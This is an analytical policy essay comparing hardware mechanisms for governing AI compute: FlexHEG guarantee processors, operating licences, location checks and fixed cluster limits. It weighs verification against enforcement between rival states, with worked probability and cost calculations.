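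Supporters of platforms reply that rival states could examine a FlexHEG device much more thoroughly than China could examine the H20. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie want an open design but recognise that a published design can still contain a deliberate weakness. People have long speculated that the US National Security Agency weakened two public encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have experts from rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to each other. They think the enclosure needs this most, because nobody can prove mathematically that it works.

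If the rivals can't work together, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor for every device. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could then make the device sign a false claim without the other. But either could stop the chip by making its processor give a wrong answer, so the owner would be less protected against shutdown. Taking the majority result of three processors would avoid this, although two makers could then outvote the owner's processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which they think is affordable.

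Rivals could also make enclosures for each other's chips, and each would have good reason to build one the other couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie reject the same arrangement for the guarantee processor because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licence check and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

An owner also needs evidence that the device he receives matches the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie would lock the factory's equipment so that it could make only that design, station staff from each bloc on site, and send the chips to randomly chosen testing centres run by someone other than the manufacturer. Inspectors would then test about one finished device in 1,000 in detail and photograph the insides of some of these. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

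1 − 0.999^1,000 = 0.63, or 63 per cent.

The chance of detection is 99 per cent with 5,000 altered chips but only 1 per cent with ten. Like random inspections for tampering, the sampling works well only against someone who needs thousands of altered chips.

Aarne and Petrie would also distribute the finished devices at random, so that a cheating owner couldn't buy up a batch he knew had been altered. This does little to protect an owner who fears spying. If 1,000 devices in a million contain a backdoor, a state that buys 10,000 at random should expect about ten with the backdoor and will almost certainly get at least one. The state would also have to examine its own chips and use encryption that doesn't depend on any single device.

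These measures would make secret alterations much harder, although nobody has yet run a production line this way. Rivals could also design and manufacture an off-switch or a location check together, and they would have less to examine than with a programmable platform. Rivals who build a platform together can confirm that it is sound when it leaves the factory, but not what future updates will do.

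### Revealing less, and keeping the right to refuse

A developer has more reason to accept a platform when the alternative is a human inspection. Guarantee processors can combine detailed receipts into one general claim, so a developer could prove that it kept to a training limit without showing anyone its logs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data centre could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only short statements that it had complied. A location check or a cluster limit can't replace an inspector when the agreement is about how developers train models.

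A series of yes-or-no answers can still reveal much more than a single one. An official could ask whether a training run used less than 10^25 operations, then whether it used less than half of that, and so on. Ten well-chosen questions would narrow the count to about a thousandth of the original range. The owner therefore has to control which questions the device answers, as well as how much each answer reveals.

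Devices that only verify give the inspected party control because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, that party always knows what it is verifying and can refuse a request, such as an illegal one. The party therefore doesn't have to trust all future updates in advance.

Verification may also be safer between rivals if the device turns out to have a flaw. Aarne and Petrie compare the two kinds of agreement with a simple model in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Breaking the agreement first pays if

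U × (1 − p) × w > 1,

where U is the value of winning an AI race, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the state that cheats first goes on to win. With their example values of U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, cheating pays only if w is above 0.74.

If the devices only verify, the other state can respond as soon as it detects cheating, so w may stay close to 0.5, and cheating is worth about 0.68. If the devices enforce rules, a state that secretly discovers a flaw can free its own chips while its rival's remain restricted. If that raises w to 0.9, cheating is worth 1.2, and the agreement is no longer stable. The result depends on how much states want to win. At U = 2, cheating is the better choice once w is above 0.56. Aarne and Petrie think the possibility of a one-sided failure could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states. They also warn that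 a verification agreement could collapse faster, because nothing stops either side from using all its chips at once.

A state's willingness to accept even a device that only verifies depends on what the state has to prove. Aarne and Petrie distinguish balance-of-power guarantees, which stop one state from getting too far ahead, from sovereignty guarantees, which let it get ahead but assure the others that it won't threaten their security, particularly their nuclear deterrents. A leading state would much prefer to give a sovereignty guarantee, because it could keep most of the benefits of its lead.

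An equal cap on training compute is a balance-of-power guarantee, and the devices could verify it by counting operations. A sovereignty guarantee could require far more intrusive monitoring. To prove that it is not developing some unforeseen way to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, a state might have to let others monitor all its research. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might come closer to being feasible if AI systems running on FlexHEG devices eventually did most of that research, but they call both kinds of guarantee speculative. The devices would then have to examine the kind of military secrets that, according to Coe and Vaynman, lead states to refuse inspections.

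## Designs that combine a common base with narrow functions

A state that distrusts future updates may still accept a programmable device if it can refuse some of the device's possible functions. Designers can make this possible by leaving out enforcement or by asking for separate consent to each function. They can also put narrow mechanisms into chips now and a platform into later chips. All three designs keep some of a platform's adaptability, but each gives up something different.

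### A common base that only verifies

A verification-only base is a FlexHEG device whose policy modules can sign claims but cannot stop the accelerator. The owner can adopt new tests as an agreement changes without giving anyone the ability to turn off the chips. However, the other parties cannot use the device to prevent violations. If a developer trains a model beyond an agreed limit, the other parties may learn of it when the developer refuses to sign the usual claim, but the model will already exist. They also cannot force the owner to install security patches, though they can reject attestations from old firmware.

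The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a public research programme to develop a base close to this. Its device would verify claims and could optionally enforce rules. It would have to support many kinds of verification and accept updates after sale. IFP compares AI developers to people selling used cars before odometers existed, when even an honest seller could not prove how far a car had travelled. The comparison is a good argument for verification but a weaker one for flexibility, because an odometer only measures distance.

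The hardware itself is difficult to limit to verification. IFP wants an interlock on the accelerator's data path, as do Petrie and Aarne, and an interlock can usually block data as well as read it. A designer could instead send the processor a copy of the traffic and give it no way to interrupt the original. That would reassure the owner, but the processor could no longer encrypt data leaving the chip, so it couldn't protect the model's weights or the links between devices.

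IFP also wants the enclosure to make the chip unusable if it detects tampering. Petrie and colleagues would keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. An owner who can confirm this separation has much less reason to worry about the update authority disabling the chip this way, but still has to worry about accidents and saboteurs.

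Between rival states, the biggest weakness of a verification-only base is that it can't show what a missing chip is doing. Suppose a state reports that 3,200 of its accelerators were lost in transit. If each can perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, then in 90 days they could perform

3,200 × 4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 10^25 operations,

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. That is enough for one training run at the EU's threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this the "missing chips problem" and suggests operating licences as a remedy, because a chip without a licence stops working wherever it is. The state would still have to show that it hadn't secretly licensed the missing chips, which Petrie and colleagues consider difficult. Adding one narrow enforcement function would therefore make the verification more reliable,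 but it would also bring back the off-switch that the owner wanted to avoid.

### A base with separate consent for each module

The closest design in the FlexHEG reports is the binding commitment, in which an owner accepts a rule and can't withdraw it for a fixed period. A designer could apply the same idea to everything the device does. Each module would need signatures from both the update authority and the inspected party. It would list the measurements it may read and the statements it may sign, and the base would prevent it from reading or signing anything else.

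Suppose two states are considering three modules: a location check, a count of training compute and a capability test. Each state has an 80 per cent chance of accepting any one module, and all the decisions are independent. If the modules come as a package, both states must accept all three, which has a 0.8^6, or 26 per cent, chance of happening. If the states can decide on each module separately, there is a 64 per cent chance of both accepting any given one, so on average they adopt about two of the three.

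Bargaining, however, can favour packages. A state might accept a capability test it dislikes in return for a location check it wants. If each required separate consent, the state could get the location check and later refuse to renew the capability test. The states could prevent this by giving both commitments the same end date, but that would recreate part of the package.

Requiring each affected party's separate consent lets the platform adapt when all of them want a change, and it protects an outvoted state from purposes it never accepted. However, nobody can impose a rule in response to a danger that one party denies. This is a serious drawback, because the party whose conduct prompted the rule often has the most reason to refuse it. Consent may also not be fully free if the owner depends on the other party for new chips, as Nvidia's customers do.

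Security patches also raise a problem of consent. The owner can refuse a patch that needs his consent, but if patches don't need it, someone has to decide what counts as a patch, and the signers could describe a new function as one. The states could instead agree to ignore claims from devices without the latest patch, which would press the owner to install it but leave the decision to him. The states would still rely on the base to restrict each module to its list, so a flaw in the base could let a module read data that the owner never agreed to share.

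### Narrow mechanisms now, a platform in later chips

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls that would let governments stop training runs above a compute threshold. They think FlexHEG is promising but needs several years of research, so they recommend working in parallel on two narrower mechanisms, operating licences (which they call offline licensing) and fixed sets. Each could work alone at first and later become a function of a FlexHEG device, which would make the mechanism harder to tamper with.

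They estimate that a firmware licence needs up to a year of research and that a fixed set needs less than a year. They rate the licence's resistance to tampering as low, the fixed set's as medium and FlexHEG's as high. The time estimates come from earlier proposals, including Petrie's for his own firmware licence, so they aren't independent evidence that the work would go so quickly.

In one design, a licence gives each chip a budget of operations, and the owner has to apply for another licence when the chip has used it up. If the licence check later moved from the accelerator's firmware to a guarantee processor, the issuer could keep its register of chips, its procedures for deciding on renewals, and perhaps its signing keys. But chips already sold would keep their weaker protection, and an attacker would prefer those for as long as they remained powerful enough.

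The fixed set may be out of date before a platform is ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, with comparable results. If two pods normally need 200 seconds to exchange an update over a slow connection, a hundredfold saving would cut this to about 2 seconds. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want governments to use fixed sets only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computing.

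Petrie and colleagues sketch a different sequence, which starts with a general verification system and improves its security over time. The first version would combine the confidential computing features of existing chips with a custom network card, which would act as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers. Locks, seals and cameras would provide most of the physical protection. If sensors detected an intruder, the system could wipe its memory and perhaps also its startup code. Governments might then require such systems for some exported chips. If rival states later wanted to rely on these systems, they could take sample components apart, compare them with the published design and use the systems until they had developed a better one.

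Petrie and colleagues' sequence makes the system adaptable from the beginning, while Al Ramiah and colleagues' sequence delivers specific limits sooner. In the early years, neither is secure against a determined state. Petrie and colleagues' sequence seems better if the first users are companies that want to prove something to customers or regulators, because those users have less reason to attack the system. If the first task is to stop chips from working for a smuggler, a licence is more useful than a flexible system for signing claims.

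Both sequences depend on someone continuing to pay for the platform after the simpler mechanisms are in use. IFP doubts that chip companies would develop it on their own, or quickly enough for the data centres now being planned. It proposes a three-year programme, costing around $30 million, to develop a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into a product, so even if the programme succeeded, only narrow mechanisms would be available for several years.

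### Ansari's ratings of 20 mechanisms

Ansari's April 2026 review helps show which mechanisms could be used during those years. He adapts his four ratings from technology readiness levels, a common nine-step scale from a basic idea (1) to a proven product (9).

| Rating | Readiness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Inspections of data centres; rough monitoring of power use; export controls |
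| Near-term | 4–6 | Location checks in software; chip registries; limits on cluster size through equipment outside the chip |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Compute metering on the chip; FlexHEG's signed claims; off-switches in hardware; tamper-resistant location checks |
| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that need several parties' signatures to start; cluster limits inside the chip |

The same function can receive different ratings depending on how engineers build it. A location check is near-term as software but requires R&D if it must withstand serious tampering. Design differences also explain an apparent disagreement about fixed sets. Al Ramiah and colleagues give a short estimate that fits designs using slower cables and physical separation between pods. They expect limits inside the chip to take several years, and Ansari calls such limits speculative.

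Ansari compares three architectures for metering compute on the chip. The first, Petrie's off-switch, has the advantage of redundancy, but its security blocks are spread across the chip with no enclosure to protect them. He also thinks 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who infer secrets from power use. The second, FlexHEG's guarantee processor, is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. The third adapts the H100's existing performance counters, and is the cheapest but the weakest against a hostile owner.

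He prefers a hybrid strategy that uses existing counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. This is sensible, but it assigns the two designs to different settings rather than combining them in one device. The comparison also treats the off-switch as a meter, although its blocks can only limit how much work a chip does between licences. They can't measure how many operations went into a particular model, which a limit on training compute requires.

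Ansari then judges how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty and voluntary action by companies. He finds that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are the least mature, including compute metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches in hardware. Inspections are an exception, because they suit a treaty well and are possible now. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors and add a platform later, if the states could tolerate the access inspectors need.

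Ansari also gives a reason not to postpone the platform. Using estimates from CNAS's 2024 report, he allows 1.5 to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms and another 4 to deploy them widely. If work had begun when his review appeared, it would finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. He thinks chipmaking, now concentrated enough for a few governments to require such features, could become less so by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario or 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are rough, but they suggest that a platform begun only after several years of experience with narrow mechanisms could come too late.

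Ansari based the ratings on published work, without testing the mechanisms or formally surveying experts, and he acknowledges that secret or proprietary work may be further along. Some of his evidence was already a year old. For example, he says that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, based on an April 2025 report in which Petrie and colleagues expected Nvidia to add this in its next generation. Other ratings may be too cautious by his own definitions. Developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, so the software version might now count as currently deployable.

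### The designs on three objectives

The best design depends on what a government wants from it.

| Objective | Verification-only base | Separate consent for each module | Narrow mechanisms now, platform later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting smuggled chips | Works, but takes years longer than a simple location check | The same delay, and a smuggler can refuse | Best, because location checks can start first |
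| Verifying a two-state limit on training compute | Best once it exists | Works if both states accept the counting module | Relies on inspectors until the platform arrives |
| Preparing for an agreement whose terms are unknown | Can add new tests but not new restrictions | Can add both, if the affected party agrees | Adaptable only once the later chips are in use |

**Detecting smuggled chips** mainly requires a location check. Petrie and colleagues agree that this doesn't need a full FlexHEG device, though an enclosure would make the result more trustworthy by protecting the chip's key. A platform could also reveal less about an honest owner, because the device could measure its own distance from a landmark and sign only a statement that it is in a permitted area. An owner could also prove that all the chips he bought for a data centre are still connected to each other, which would show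 that none had gone elsewhere. These improvements are useful, but they don't justify leaving smuggling unchecked for several years.

Separate consent is less of an obstacle here than it seems, because if most honest owners accept the location module, officials can concentrate on those who refuse. They would still need a register of chips, because without one they would not notice a smuggled chip that never responds.

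**A two-state limit on training compute** is much harder for narrow mechanisms. Neither a location check nor a cluster limit counts operations. A licence with a compute budget looks more promising, but it limits the chip's total work and not the work that goes into one model. Suppose a state has 100,000 accelerators that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they reach 10^25 in

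10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. A budget small enough to guarantee that no model exceeded 10^25 operations would stop almost all the state's ordinary computing after those three days. A larger budget would leave room for a forbidden run.

A verification-only base suits this objective best, because a guarantee processor can distinguish one large run from many small ones. The base would still need a register and inspections to deal with missing chips. Requiring separate consent should add little difficulty, since both states would already have agreed to the limit. Each could accept the counting module for a fixed term and decide later about anything else.

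Adaptability matters most when an agreement's terms are unknown. A verification-only base would probably be enough if the agreement depended on proof. If the agreement required chips to block certain work automatically, the base would need new hardware unless its designers had included an interlock that could block data.

Narrow mechanisms can also contribute to this objective, because an agreement needs some things that aren't on the chip. Ansari recommends that governments start coordinating now on standards for chip registries and hardware security. Inspectors could use a registry whether a later agreement limited training, location or the sharing of models.

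A government could also combine the designs in the table, starting with location checks and later introducing a base that only verifies, with separate consent for each new test. This sequence would suit rival states better than moving from location checks to a platform with forced updates, but it would never give them automatic enforcement against an unwilling owner.

### When adaptability is worth a delay

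A simple calculation shows how much a government should be willing to wait for a platform. Suppose it can have a narrow mechanism now or a platform in four years. There is a 50 per cent chance that its objective will change once, after either one would be in place. New hardware for the new objective would take 5 years to design and deploy, which is within the range that Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply, while an update to the platform would take 0.25 years. The expected time without coverage after a change is then

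narrow mechanism: 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 years

platform: 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 years.

The platform saves about 2.4 years, but it leaves the original objective uncovered for the four years before it is ready, so the government is about 1.6 years worse off than with the narrow mechanism.

The result depends on the assumptions that a year without coverage does equal harm before and after the change and that both mechanisms work equally well. It also depends on the narrow mechanism being useless for the new objective, the platform already having every sensor and connection it needs, and nobody starting on the new hardware until the objective changes. The last assumption favours the platform, because a manufacturer might see the change coming. So does the assumption that the new objective requires new hardware, since a firmware update might be enough.

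If only the chance of change varies, the platform breaks even when

chance of change × (5 − 0.25) = 4,

which gives 84 per cent. A government would have to be fairly sure that its objective would change before it chose to wait four years with nothing in place. If the platform were only one year late, a 21 per cent chance would be enough.

Using the narrow mechanism for the first four years and the platform afterwards avoids most of this trade-off. If the objective changes after the platform arrives, the expected time without coverage is only 0.125 years, as long as work on the narrow mechanism doesn't delay the platform. But the government has to pay for both, and if the objective changed after one year, it would still have no suitable mechanism for the next three years, compared with five if it had planned only for the narrow one.
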